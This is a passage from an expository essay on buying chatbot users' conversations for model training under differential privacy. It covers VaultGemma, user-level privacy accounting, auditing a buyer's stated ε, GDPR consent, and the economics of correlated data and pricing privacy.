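The buyer also has to track the total privacy loss. Adding up an ε for each of many thousands of steps would give a uselessly large figure, so engineers add up a related measure, the Rényi loss, and convert the sum to ε at the end. In the bound that Boenisch and colleagues use, the sum is proportional to the number of steps times q²/σ². Doubling the noise σ therefore cuts the sum to a quarter.

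Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's AI chips, with about 518,000 text sequences in each step. The batches had to be this large because of the noise. At the model's σ of 0.614, the noise across a billion parameters has a length of about 19,400 × C, while the length of the summed clipped gradients is at most 518,000 × C. In a batch of 5,000, the noise would be almost four times as long as the largest possible sum.

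The result has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. It is much weaker than a recent model of the same size and about as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, no privacy | GPT-2 1.5B, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a scene continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
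| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Privacy explains only part of the gap, because VaultGemma also uses the older architecture and training recipe of Gemma 2. Trivia scores probably drop so much because the noise hides facts that appear in only a few documents, whether or not they are private.

To test for memorisation, Sinha and colleagues took about a million training passages, gave VaultGemma 50 tokens of each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. It never did, even approximately, whereas every earlier Gemma model reproduced some passages.

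### What one ε covers

VaultGemma's ε of 2 covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 800 words. Suppose Ana's conversations fill 100 sequences. Under the basic bound, each sequence can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e², so her ε is 200. The factor for all her data is then e²⁰⁰, an 87-digit number, which is too large for the guarantee to rule anything out.

The δ becomes useless much sooner. For someone with k sequences, the basic bound multiplies δ by (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). With VaultGemma's figures, the product exceeds 1 at 13 sequences, about 10,000 words, and the bound then guarantees nothing. The coding customer in the first section, who used 31 million tokens, would fill about 30,000 sequences.

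Even a single document can have an ε above 2. Google's training data can include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. A short document that appears seven times can therefore have an ε of 14.

Record-level guarantees also protect people unequally. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, studied emails from employees of Enron, an American energy company. The median sender contributed two emails and the busiest 5,049. At an ε of 0.5 per email, the basic bound gives the median sender an ε of 1 and the busiest about 2,500. A buyer who paid both for an ε of 0.5 would, at the same rate, owe the busiest sender thousands of times more than they had been paid.

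### Protecting everything a person wrote

Chua and colleagues compare two ways to train a model with user-level privacy. The buyer can limit each person to a fixed number of records and add enough noise to hide all of that person's records at once. Alternatively, the buyer can sample random people instead of random records, average each person's gradients and clip that average, so that a person counts once per step no matter how much they wrote.

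Chua and colleagues used both methods to fine-tune a small version of GPT-2 on the Enron emails. The table gives the perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| ε per sender | Random emails, up to 10 per sender | Random senders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.2 | 34.0 |
| 3 | 31.5 | 31.3 |
| 8 | 28.5 | 29.9 |
| No privacy | 19.5 | – |

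Even at ε = 8, perplexity is 46% higher than without differential privacy. The increase should be smaller for a large chatbot company, because the same noise has less effect in a larger group. The Enron data has about 18,000 senders, and ChatGPT has more than 900 million users.

In *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, Ganesh and Charles (2025) found that earlier work added far more noise than necessary when drawing random records. At a fixed δ, the basic bound on ε grows exponentially with the number of records per person, but they proved that the true growth is close to linear. They fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on posts from the programming site Stack Overflow and on news articles. Drawing random records and drawing random people both improved the model, and drawing random people usually worked better.

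The buyer has to choose a limit on the number of records per person before training. Ganesh and Charles, drawing records at random, had good results with the limit set to the median number that people hold, which means discarding most of what heavy users wrote. Conversations beyond the limit are worth nothing to such a buyer, who should therefore pay for each person's privacy loss, ε, rather than by the token.

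Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* describes the Spanish next-word model in Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. In 2022 it became the first neural network in a commercial product that a company had trained directly on user data and announced with a formal differential privacy guarantee (ε = 8.9). Phones trained the model on what their owners typed, and Google combined the phones' updates. A keyboard model is far smaller than a chatbot's, though, and a chatbot company already holds its users' conversations because its servers must process them to reply.

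There seems to be no larger successor to VaultGemma. Google Research's list of posts up to July 2026 includes a private training library and a private way to study how people use chatbots, but no new private language model. Attention has moved to fine-tuning. Sinha's *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (2026) presents the open-source library behind VaultGemma as a tool for companies to fine-tune models on their own data. Sinha and colleagues warned in 2025 that private fine-tuning leaves the original training data unprotected. This matters less to people who sell conversations, because they sell only the text used in fine-tuning.

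A recent experiment suggests that fine-tuning can work at a fairly small ε. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, rewarded a model with 1.5 billion parameters for correct solutions to problems whose answers a program can check. A user's coding session could supply similar data if tests show whether the code works. At ε = 8 per problem, the model kept 85% of the gain from non-private training on one set of mathematics problems and 90% on another, but only 45% on common-sense questions. With the noise for ε = 1, accuracy on the first mathematics set fell by at most 1.2 points. But ε again covers one problem, so the guarantee weakens for a person who supplies many.

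None of these projects trained a chatbot on its own users' conversations with an ε for each user.

### A different ε for each person

Under the payment schedule, people who mind privacy loss less sell more ε, so the training run has to apply different privacy limits to different people. Boenisch and colleagues developed two ways to do this.

In the Scale method, people who accept a larger ε get a higher clipping limit. Suppose half of the people chose an ε that requires noise of twice their clipping limit (σ = 2), and the other half chose one that requires noise equal to their limit (σ = 1). The buyer can meet both requirements by clipping the first half at 0.67 × C and the second half at 1.33 × C, then adding noise of 1.33 × C to the total. If the buyer instead clipped everyone at C and used σ = 2, the noise would be 2 × C, or 50% larger. The clipping limit plays the same role as a person's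 weight in a noisy average.

The other method, Sample, gives everyone the same limit but draws records into batches more often from people who accept weaker privacy. In sampling schemes like this, a person's risk can depend on other people's choices, so sellers have reason to prefer Scale.

In one experiment, 34% of the records had an ε of 1, 43% had 2 and 23% had 3. Scale raised accuracy on a standard set of small photographs from 52.8% to 58.0%. For a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, with ε from 5 to 10, accuracy rose only from 75.9% to 76.5%. The lower figure in each case comes from training with the strictest ε for everyone, which Cyffers and Ziani consider too weak a baseline. Boenisch and colleagues assume that each record comes from a different person, so a buyer of conversations would have to combine their method with user-level clipping.

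*Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter* (Feldman and Zrnic, 2020) shows how to waste less of the privacy people sell. Standard accounting assumes that everyone's gradient is as long as the clipping limit, but many are shorter, and the privacy loss in a step grows with the square of the gradient's length. The buyer can instead keep a running total of each person's loss and stop training on their data once it reaches the ε they sold. Someone whose gradients are half as long as the limit loses only a quarter as much privacy per step, so an ε that lasts 100 steps at the limit lasts them 400.

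Older accounting rules require the privacy losses to be fixed in advance, but the length of a gradient in step 50 depends on the noisy results of the first 49 steps. Feldman and Zrnic prove that stopping at the limit is still safe.

Individual accounting has brought modest gains so far. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, it raised accuracy from 93.3% to 93.6%. A likely reason, according to Boenisch and colleagues, is that the records that stay in longest are those the model already predicts well, so it learns little more from them. Each person's running total of ε also depends on what they wrote, so paying people by how much ε they had used would reveal something about their text. Buyers should therefore base payments on the ε people agreed to sell.

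Fallah and colleagues' schedule requires a formula for how the error changes when one person sells a little more ε. Such a formula exists for an average but not for model training, where each step computes a noisy average of gradients and the next step's gradients depend on the result. As Cyffers and Ziani point out, making those sums of gradients as accurate as possible doesn't guarantee the best final model. More is known when everyone has the same ε. *Optimal User-Level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization and Mean Estimation with Heavy Tails* (Lowy, 2026) determines the best possible accuracy, up to logarithmic factors, for convex problems, but training a neural network isn't a convex problem.

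A buyer could use experiments to estimate how much ε is worth. Sinha and colleagues predicted VaultGemma's final training loss to within 1% from tests with different model sizes, numbers of steps and ratios of noise to batch size. Under Scale, buying more ε from some people mainly lowers that ratio, so a buyer might use similar forecasts to roughly price each person's ε. Nobody seems to have tried this.

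### What the seller has to take on trust

Under central privacy, the buyer's staff can still read the raw conversations. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported in September that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. They read a user's prompt, summarise what the user wants and rate several possible replies. They don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. Some of the users had asked ChatGPT not to share the content. OpenAI first runs the text through a model that removes personal information, but acknowledges that the model can miss some.

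A company could do all this and still train its model at ε = 0.1. Ana's payment covers only harm from the finished model. If she also minds a stranger reading about her illness, the buyer has to pay her separately for that or agree not to let anyone read her chats.

*PromptPET* (2026) describes a system that can reduce this exposure. It runs a language model on the user's own computer to disguise sensitive details before the chatbot company sees the prompt. In 2,182 real queries, chosen because they contained private information, its detector found 7,911 such details. But a buyer who wants to train on realistic medical questions may need some of the details the system hides.

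Another option is confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while the computer is processing it. Kerner (2026) reported in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the Canadian company Cohere offers this to business customers, so that neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can see their prompts. The service covers using a model, but not training it. A similar arrangement for training would also have to exclude human raters.

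Sellers can't easily check the buyer's ε either. Boenisch and colleagues cite research that found it impractical to work out a model's guarantee by sending it queries. If the buyer cooperates, an auditor can test the stated ε by writing 1,000 artificial conversations, tossing a coin to decide whether each one goes into the training data, and then guessing from the trained model which ones were included. If the buyer states an ε of 1 for each conversation, and leaving δ aside, the auditor should guess at most about 730 correctly on average. If the auditor gets 900 right, the true ε must be about 2.2 or more, and the buyer's statement is false.

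A low score is much weaker evidence. If the auditor gets 550 right, ε is probably at least 0.2, but it could also be 10. Zhao and colleagues point out that audits in general give only a lower bound on leakage. In an experiment by Boenisch and colleagues, an attack that tried to tell which records a model had trained on scored 0.537 for records with an ε of 10, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The guarantee at that ε would allow near-certainty. An audit that weak can catch a buyer who forgot to add the noise, but not one who promises an ε of 2 and trains at 10.

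A buyer can prove that ε is small only by showing how it trained the model. It would need to publish its training code and let outsiders verify that this code ran on the right data. Cohere plans to publish the software that serves its models so that independent auditors can check that it doesn't log or leak data. A buyer could do the same with its training software, but auditors would also need to see the settings, especially the noise and the clipping limit.

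### Selling again and withdrawing

A company that stores conversations will want to use them for its next model too, and each new model adds to the sellers' privacy loss. With normal noise, the total grows more slowly than the sum of the ε values. Gboard's Spanish model had a loss of ρ = 0.81 in a version of the Rényi measure that simply adds up from one model to the next. The standard conversion is ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ)), which gives 9.4 at Google's δ of 10⁻¹⁰. (A tighter conversion gives Google's 8.9.) For people whose typing went into several models with the same noise, the results are:

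| Models | Total ρ | Total ε | Sum of the separate ε values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| 2 | 1.62 | 13.8 | 18.9 |
| 4 | 3.24 | 20.5 | 37.8 |

The buyer should keep one account of each person's privacy loss for as long as it holds the data. Feldman and Zrnic's method can do this across separate projects, because it allows each new analysis to depend on earlier results. It doesn't help when a person sells to different companies. If Ana sells the same kind of conversations to OpenAI and to Meta, neither company can see her total privacy loss.

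A person can also withdraw consent at any time under Article 7 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, but Article 17 then entitles the person to have the data erased unless the company has another legal ground for keeping them. If Ana withdraws and the company has no such ground, it must leave her chats out of its next model. It is less clear whether the company must also do something about an existing model. In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said that a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant. A small ε for each person would support the argument that a model is anonymous, since the model would be almost the same without Ana's chats.

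The GDPR does not forbid paying for consent, but the consent must be freely given. Regulators have to consider whether a contract requires consent to processing that it doesn't need, and people must be able to refuse or withdraw consent without being penalized. The European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines accept some incentives if the company can show that people still had a free choice. In a 2024 opinion, the Board found that large platforms usually can't obtain valid consent to targeted advertising if the only alternative is paying a fee. A large discount for sharing data may raise similar questions. A company could instead rely on a contract of sale, but the GDPR doesn't allow companies to process health data on that basis, so conversations about illness would normally need explicit consent.

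A buyer may not be able to reclaim money from someone who withdraws, so people could take the payment and withdraw the next day. The buyer can avoid this by paying for each model when its training ends. Ana then receives money only for losses she has already incurred, and withdrawing affects only her future sales.

The buyer must also tell people at the start who will see their data. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) cites a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that this duty applies when a company collects data, even if the recipients cannot identify anyone. OpenAI did not answer when Cox asked where it tells users that people may read their chats, but pointed to a help page after publication.

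### Made-up conversations

The payment schedule assumes verifiable data. The company can verify from its own server records that someone typed the words in a conversation, but not that the conversation is genuine, because a person who expects to be paid can type anything.

WildChat is a public collection of chats whose creators gave people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found huge spikes in the later data from large numbers of prompts with identical templates for tasks such as translation, so they left out everything from September 2024 onwards. Even the earlier chats over-represented heavy users compared with Microsoft's Copilot. The offer naturally attracted people who needed a lot of free computing, so these users weren't necessarily cheating, but the chats were a poor sample of ordinary use.

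Paying for ε instead of volume removes one reason to produce filler, because extra conversations earn nothing, but it creates a reason to fake conversations. Suppose that under the worked schedule, ε = 1 − c, Dora has another chatbot write her side of the conversations. The text reveals nothing about her, so she can claim a sensitivity of zero and sell an ε of 1 for 50 cents without losing any privacy. With real conversations, she gains 32 cents after subtracting the value of the privacy she loses. Someone with a sensitivity of 80 cents gains 2 cents with real conversations and 50 with fake ones. The most privacy-sensitive people therefore gain the most from faking, and the buyer gives their fake text the greatest weight in training.

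The schedule can't prevent this, because the claim of zero is true for the text that Dora hands over. People who avoid sensitive topics cause the same problem. If Ana discusses her illness only with a different chatbot, exposing the rest of her chats would do her little harm. She truthfully reports a low sensitivity, and the buyer gets her recipes and emails but none of the medical questions it wanted.

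The buyer could offer to buy only conversations that took place before it announced the purchase. People can still withhold those conversations but can't invent them, so the data fit the model's assumption again. This works well only once, since users who expect another offer will adapt.

The buyer can check conversations after the first payment for sudden changes. Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 Copilot users for up to six months and found that individuals hardly changed their habits. The complexity of their messages rose by 6–10%, while the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large. A person whose chats change abruptly after the first payment may be producing filler, though they may also have started a new job. Clipping also helps by limiting how much one person's text, real or not, can change the model.

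Clipping and the schedule both depend on knowing which accounts belong to the same person. Under the worked schedule, a person earns 50 cents for selling an ε of 1, but someone who sells an ε of 0.1 from each of ten accounts earns 9.5 cents per account, or 95 cents in total. The user-level guarantee then covers each account separately, and the person's total ε is up to 1, as in the single sale. A buyer with a graded price list therefore needs to verify identities, which means collecting more personal data from sellers.

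## What one person's sale reveals about other people

All the schemes so far pay the person who typed a conversation for the privacy they lose by selling it. But people write about each other, so a seller's chats can contain other people's secrets. A buyer can also learn about someone no seller mentions, by studying enough people who resemble them.

### Other people's secrets

Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, give the example of Alice, who texts her friend Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob asks about custody of the children and then tells Charlie the news. If the developer deletes everything Alice wrote, Bob's question and his message to Charlie still reveal the divorce. User-level privacy has the same gap, because it covers only what Alice wrote. Brown and colleagues found a real case in the Enron emails, where an employee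 sent their wife's social security number to a colleague to arrange insurance. The wife didn't work at Enron and hadn't written any of the emails.

Differential privacy gives some protection to people who appear in someone else's data, but the sellers choose how much. If only one seller mentions Alice, and that seller accepts an ε of 1, the model can't reveal more about her than an ε of 1 allows. A secret that appears in the data of k people has a privacy loss of up to k × ε. Suppose Alice sells nothing, but Bob and Charlie each sell data that mentions her divorce, at an ε of 1. Their data together can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e², or 7.4, so a stranger who thought there was a 10% chance that she was divorced could raise the estimate to 45%. If ten friends sell, the factor is up to 22,000, which is too large for the guarantee to protect her. Secrets that many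 people know can still be sensitive. More than 300 journalists worked on the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies, for over a year before they published anything.

The payment schedule makes this problem worse. Bob's sensitivity includes only the harm he expects for himself, and revealing Alice's divorce would hurt him little. He can honestly report a low sensitivity, and the buyer then purchases more ε from him than it would have from Alice. The participation constraint doesn't protect her, because it covers only people who deal with the buyer.

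Brown and colleagues consider counting every conversation a person took part in, including the replies, as that person's data. This would cover Bob's question about custody but not his message to Charlie. A guarantee for each secret would cover both, but someone would have to find every mention of the divorce, including hints. Differential privacy is attractive because it doesn't require such judgements. Brown and colleagues also argue that one user can't consent for everyone who shares a secret. They conclude that developers should train public models only on text that people wrote for the public, and use private text only to adapt a model for the person who wrote it.

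That would rule out buying conversations altogether. The objection matters less for preference labels on public questions, which rarely mention anyone.

The law gives third parties some protection against recordings. *Explaining all-party consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about a dozen US states require every participant to agree before anyone records a conversation. It cites liability of $5,000 per violation in California and a proposed judgment of $1.1 billion against Meta. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes similar lawsuits over AI voice agents, meeting notetakers and built-in assistants. But the supply of recordings is growing. *People Are Starting to Record Every Conversation They Have Without Disclosing It* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that some people in tech circles record all their conversations, at work and in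 private. A rule about recording also doesn't help Alice if Bob types her news into a chatbot.

### What similar people reveal

Differential privacy deliberately doesn't prevent inferences about a person that could be made without their data. *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer. The finding raises her premiums whether or not she took part, so her participation doesn't cause the harm. The finding also helps her, because she joins a programme to stop smoking. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) accepts that others know more about the smoker after the study, but doesn't count this as a leak of the smoker's information.

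The same can happen with chatbots. Suppose 1,000 people whose questions follow a certain pattern sell their data to a company at ε = 0.1, and 600 of them have a particular illness. The company's noisy count puts the share between 57% and 63%. Fiona has sold nothing, so her own ε is zero, but the company can see from her messages that her questions follow the pattern, and it estimates about a 60% chance that she is ill. The estimate would have been practically the same if she had sold her data.

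A dispute about the US census is a real example. In 2021, Kenny and colleagues used names and addresses to predict the race or ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina. Predictions based on differentially private census data were as accurate as those based on the ordinary 2010 data, and the researchers concluded that the census's new method might not protect everyone's privacy. Ten specialists replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021) that the method had worked as intended. The predictions use a general relationship between names, places and ethnicity, and the prediction for a person can change when they move house. The specialists write that calling this a violation would "define science to be a privacy attack".

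There is good reason to keep inference out of ε, since a buyer that could learn nothing general from the data would have no use for it. But Fiona may still mind the inference. To protect her, the buyer would have to restrict how it uses the finding, for example by promising never to apply it to individual users.

### Why the price falls when others sell

Inference also affects what people charge. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) measures a person's loss of privacy by how much the buyer's estimate of that person improves. The loss is 0 if the buyer has learned nothing about the person and 1 if it knows everything it wanted to know.

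Suppose a buyer wants to estimate two sisters' inherited risk of a disease. The true risks of the sisters, Greta and Hanna, have a correlation of ρ. Each sister's data shows her risk with a random error whose variance equals that of the risk itself.

1. If only Greta sells, the buyer's squared error about her falls by half, so her loss is 0.5.
2. Hanna's loss is then ρ²/2, although she has sold nothing. At ρ = 0.9, it is 0.405.
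3. If Hanna sells too, each sister's loss is 2/(4 − ρ²), or 0.627.
4. Hanna's own sale therefore adds only 0.222 to her loss, and the buyer has to pay her only for that.

If each sister would need $20 to accept a loss of 1, the prices are:

| Correlation ρ | Loss if only the other sister sells | Loss if both sell | Lowest price each sister accepts when the other sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | $10.00 |
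| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.533 | $8.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.627 | $4.44 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.667 | $3.33 |

If the data contained no error, the price would fall to almost nothing as ρ approached 1.

Now suppose that complete knowledge of one sister is worth only $10 to the buyer, half of what it would cost her. The data should stay private, and it would if the buyer dealt with only one sister. At ρ = 0.9, Greta's data alone is worth $9.05 to the buyer, including what it reveals about Hanna, but Greta wants $10 for it. If the buyer deals with both sisters, however, it can offer them $4.44 each. It then pays $8.88 for information worth $12.54, and each sister is left $8.10 worse off than if the buyer had never made an offer. The participation constraint still holds, because a sister who refused while the other sold would also be $8.10 worse off.

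The sisters could avoid this by refusing together. If Greta expects Hanna to refuse, she wants $10 again and turns down the $4.44. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that when several outcomes are possible, people end up at the one the buyer prefers. The buyer could guarantee both sales by paying Greta $10, after which Hanna would accept $4.44, but the $14.44 total is more than the data is worth. People with similar data therefore have a reason to bargain as a group.

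People who sell their data at a low price may still care about their privacy. Some developers, for example, may accept the discount on Meta's contributor tier because their competitors already share similar code.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the market works well if the people who value their privacy most have data unrelated to anyone else's. Otherwise it can do more harm than good, even if the correlations are weak. In one of their examples, ten people value their privacy at slightly less than their information is worth to the buyer, and another ten value theirs much more. By their formulas, if the second group values its privacy at five times the buyer's gain, a correlation of 0.08 between members of the two groups is enough to make the market harmful. Competition between buyers doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse. Acemoglu and colleagues propose that an intermediary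 transform each person's data to remove whatever it reveals about others. This could work for targeted advertising, but a chatbot developer mostly wants the patterns that people have in common.

The standard cost model leads to the opposite conclusion about prices because sensitivity in that model is the harm a person expects if she stays out. When Greta's sale raises that harm for Hanna, the buyer owes Hanna more for each unit of ε. The results differ because c × ε is the most harm that Hanna's own sale could do to her, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues calculate the average harm. Neither payment covers the harm that Greta's sale does to Hanna.

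Differential privacy would limit that harm if the sisters were the only people with related data. If Greta sells an ε of 0.1, the result can change the odds anyone gives to a claim about Hanna by at most about 10%. But if a million similar people each sell an ε of 0.1, that limit no longer holds, because their privacy losses add up.

### When other people's data helps

Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020), in *The Economics of Social Data*, study a case in which other people's sales can also help. A data company pays shoppers to report how much they want a product. It shares all the reports with every shopper and sells them to the producer, which then sets a price for each shopper. The shoppers learn more about what the product is worth to them, but the producer learns how much it can charge.

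The company has to pay each shopper

3/8 × (G(all) − G(others)),

where G(all) is the share of the variation in people's willingness to pay that all the reports explain together, and G(others) is the share explained without this shopper's report. Suppose there are 100 shoppers who all value the product equally, and one report explains half of the variation. All 100 reports then explain 99.01% of it, and 99 reports explain 99.00%. Reading the model's units as dollars, the company pays the shoppers a total of 0.4 cents and charges the producer $24.75. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that this is why small payments persuade people to give up private data.

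In this example, each shopper loses 13 cents because the higher prices outweigh what the shoppers learn. If a single report explained only a tenth of the variation, each shopper would gain 6 cents, because people who know little about a product learn more from others.

In another of their cases, other people's sales can only help. Patients differ in how much they need a therapy but all misjudge its risks in the same way. The producer can't learn Fiona's needs from other patients' reports, but she can use them to correct her own misjudgement. Here the market can fail in the other direction. The company can't make a profit because it can't pay patients less on account of what others have revealed, so nobody collects the data even if sharing it would benefit everyone.

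A chatbot that learns how people describe the first signs of an illness is closer to the therapy case, since it can help Fiona recognise her own symptoms, but a company that uses the same model to set her insurance premium is closer to the shoppers' case. *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (2026) finds that some customers who never dealt with the firm that disclosed the data gain and others lose, depending on which side of a seller's pricing threshold they are on.

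### When people choose their own ε

When everyone benefits from a result, each person also has a reason to leave the loss of privacy to others. *Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels* (Bassily, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) studies groups that share data without payment. Under local privacy, each member adds noise to their own number before sharing it, and the group averages the results. Members want an accurate average and a small privacy loss. Anyone who stays out has only their own number.

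Suppose 1,000 people each have a sensitivity of $1 and would pay $250 to reduce the squared error by 1. The variance of their data is 1/4, as in the earlier examples.

| Arrangement | ε | Typical error, in points | Privacy cost per person | Total cost per person, including error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody shares | 0 | 50 | $0 | $62.50 |
| Each person chooses ε | 0.1 | 45 | $0.10 | $50.16 |
| Best ε for the group | 1 | 4.7 | $1.00 | $1.56 |

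Everyone would be much better off if they all chose ε = 1, but nobody wants to do so alone. If Ana raised her ε from 0.1 to 1 while the others stayed at 0.1, she would lose another 90 cents' worth of privacy. The improvement in the average would be worth $49.50 to the whole group but only 5 cents to her.

Bassily and colleagues show that when k people each choose their own ε, they choose one that is too small by a factor of k^(1/3), which is 10 in a group of 1,000 and 100 in a group of a million. Larger groups can therefore do worse. If 2,000 people took part in the example, each would choose an ε of 0.063, and the average would be less accurate than a single person's own number.

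These figures assume that a person's privacy cost doesn't depend on the size of the group. Bassily and colleagues also let the cost grow or shrink with group size. It can grow if each additional member might misuse the data, and it can shrink if the group uses cryptography to combine the numbers so that outsiders see only the total. In large groups, free choice improves accuracy substantially only if the cost shrinks faster than one over the square root of the group's size. Even then, total costs exceed the lowest possible by a factor of order n^(2/3), where n is the number of people. For a million people, that is about 10,000, ignoring constants.

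Most of the loss disappears if a central organiser sets one ε for everyone and people decide only whether to join. Bassily and colleagues prove that, in large groups, this rule comes within a constant factor of the best arrangement, whether or not privacy costs depend on the group's size. When those costs don't grow too quickly with size, the factor is at most (c_max/c_min)^(2/3), where c_max and c_min are the highest and lowest sensitivities. So if the most sensitive person is eight times as sensitive as the least, total costs are at most four times the minimum.

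The organiser can't always choose the ε that would be best if everyone had to stay. In one example, four people have a sensitivity of 0.1 and a fifth has 0.4. The best common ε for all five is 1.71, but the fifth person would do slightly better alone and so would leave.

In their model, only people who join get the result. Staying out is more attractive when the result is a chatbot that anyone can use. In the example with 1,000 people, if the other 999 shared at ε = 1 and Ana could see the average without joining, joining would cost her $1 in privacy and improve the average by an amount worth 0.06 cents to her. She would join only if the buyer paid her almost $1.

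## When the buyer does not know how sensitivities are distributed

Fallah and colleagues assume that everyone knows F, the distribution of privacy sensitivities, and the buyer in their model uses it to calculate virtual costs. This assumption is still common. *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples*, from February 2026, also starts from a distribution whose virtual cost never decreases. A real buyer would have to guess or estimate F, and could get it wrong.

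### A wrong guess that only costs money

Suppose the first small amount of a person's ε is worth $1 per unit to a company, and the value of additional ε falls linearly to zero at ε = 1. The company does best to buy from each person until additional ε is worth only that person's virtual cost, ψ(c), so it sets ε = 1 − ψ(c). It assumes that sensitivities are uniformly distributed between $0 and $1, so the virtual cost of a person with sensitivity c is 2c. It therefore buys ε = 1 − 2c from people with sensitivities below 50 cents and nothing from anyone else. Under the payment rule, each seller receives 1/4 − c² dollars.

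Dora, whose sensitivity is 20 cents, sells an ε of 0.6 for 21 cents and keeps 9 cents after her privacy loss. If she claimed 30 cents, she would keep 8. Other people's sensitivities don't affect this comparison, so reporting 20 cents is her best choice even if the company's guess about how sensitivities are distributed is far off, and the company bears the cost of that mistake.

The table compares this schedule with the best schedule for each of two other populations. In the first, the share of people with a sensitivity below c dollars is c², so a quarter of people are below 50 cents and the true virtual cost is 1.5c. In the second, the share is √c, so 71% are below 50 cents and the true virtual cost is 3c.

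| Population | Schedule | Average ε | Average payment | Company's net gain per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% below 50 cents | based on the wrong guess | 0.08 | 3.1 cents | 3.1 cents |
| 25% below 50 cents | best | 0.15 | 7.4 cents | 3.7 cents |
| 71% below 50 cents | based on the wrong guess | 0.47 | 14.1 cents | 14.1 cents |
| 71% below 50 cents | best | 0.38 | 7.7 cents | 15.4 cents |

In the first population, the company buys too little and loses 16% of its possible gain. In the second, it spends 84% more than it should to get 22% more ε, and loses 8%. It would lose nothing from its mistake if sensitivities actually ranged evenly up to $2, because the virtual cost would still be 2c and its schedule would still be the best one.

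### A wrong guess that breaks honesty

In the full model, a person's ε also depends on other people's reports. A wrong F can do more damage there because the payment rule in Fallah and colleagues' main text uses averages that the buyer calculates from F.

Suppose the company plans to buy ε = 1 − c from Dora, where c is the sensitivity she reports in dollars, if the other users turn out to be reluctant, and nothing if they turn out to be eager. It thinks both cases equally likely, so it promises her (1 − c²)/4 dollars either way, half of what she would receive if it always bought. If those odds are right, honesty is best for her on average. But suppose the others are always reluctant. Dora's true sensitivity is 20 cents, so if she reports it honestly, she receives 24 cents for a loss of 16 cents. If she claims 40 cents, she receives 21 cents for a loss of 12 cents, which leaves her a cent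 better off. An honest person with a sensitivity of 60 cents receives 16 cents for a loss of 24 cents, so the participation constraint fails too.

The version in Fallah and colleagues' appendix avoids this by calculating payments from the actual reports. The company then pays Dora 48 cents if it buys her data and nothing if it doesn't, and a wrong F again costs only the company. A buyer who is unsure of F should use that version.

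### When the virtual cost falls

Even a buyer who knows F exactly has a problem if the distribution is irregular. Suppose 10% of people have sensitivities spread evenly between 0 and 50 cents, and the other 90% between 50 cents and $1. For a sensitivity c up to 50 cents, the virtual cost is 2c, which reaches $1 at 50 cents. Just above 50 cents, the virtual cost drops to about 56 cents, then rises again as 2c − 4/9 dollars.

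Under the rule ε = 1 − ψ(c), the company would buy an ε of 0.02 from someone whose c is 49 cents and 0.42 from someone whose c is 51 cents, so no payments can make both of them report c honestly.

Economists repair this by ironing, which Myerson introduced for auctions. Since ε must not rise with the sensitivity, the best the company can do around the drop is to buy the same amount from a whole range of people, and then only their average virtual cost matters. The company finds the range as follows:

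1. It picks a level that the virtual cost reaches both before and after the drop. At 66.7 cents, this happens at sensitivities of 33.3 and 55.6 cents (1/3 and 5/9 of a dollar).
2. It works out the average virtual cost of the people between those two points. About 3.3% of the population are in the part below 50 cents and average 83.3 cents. Another 10% are in the part above and average 61.1 cents. Together they average 66.7 cents.
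3. The average equals the level, so the range is right. If it didn't, the company would try another level.

Everyone in the range now has a virtual cost of 66.7 cents and sells an ε of 1/3 for 21.3 cents. Below the range, ε is 1 − 2c as before. Above it, ε falls from 1/3, reaching zero at a sensitivity of 72 cents.

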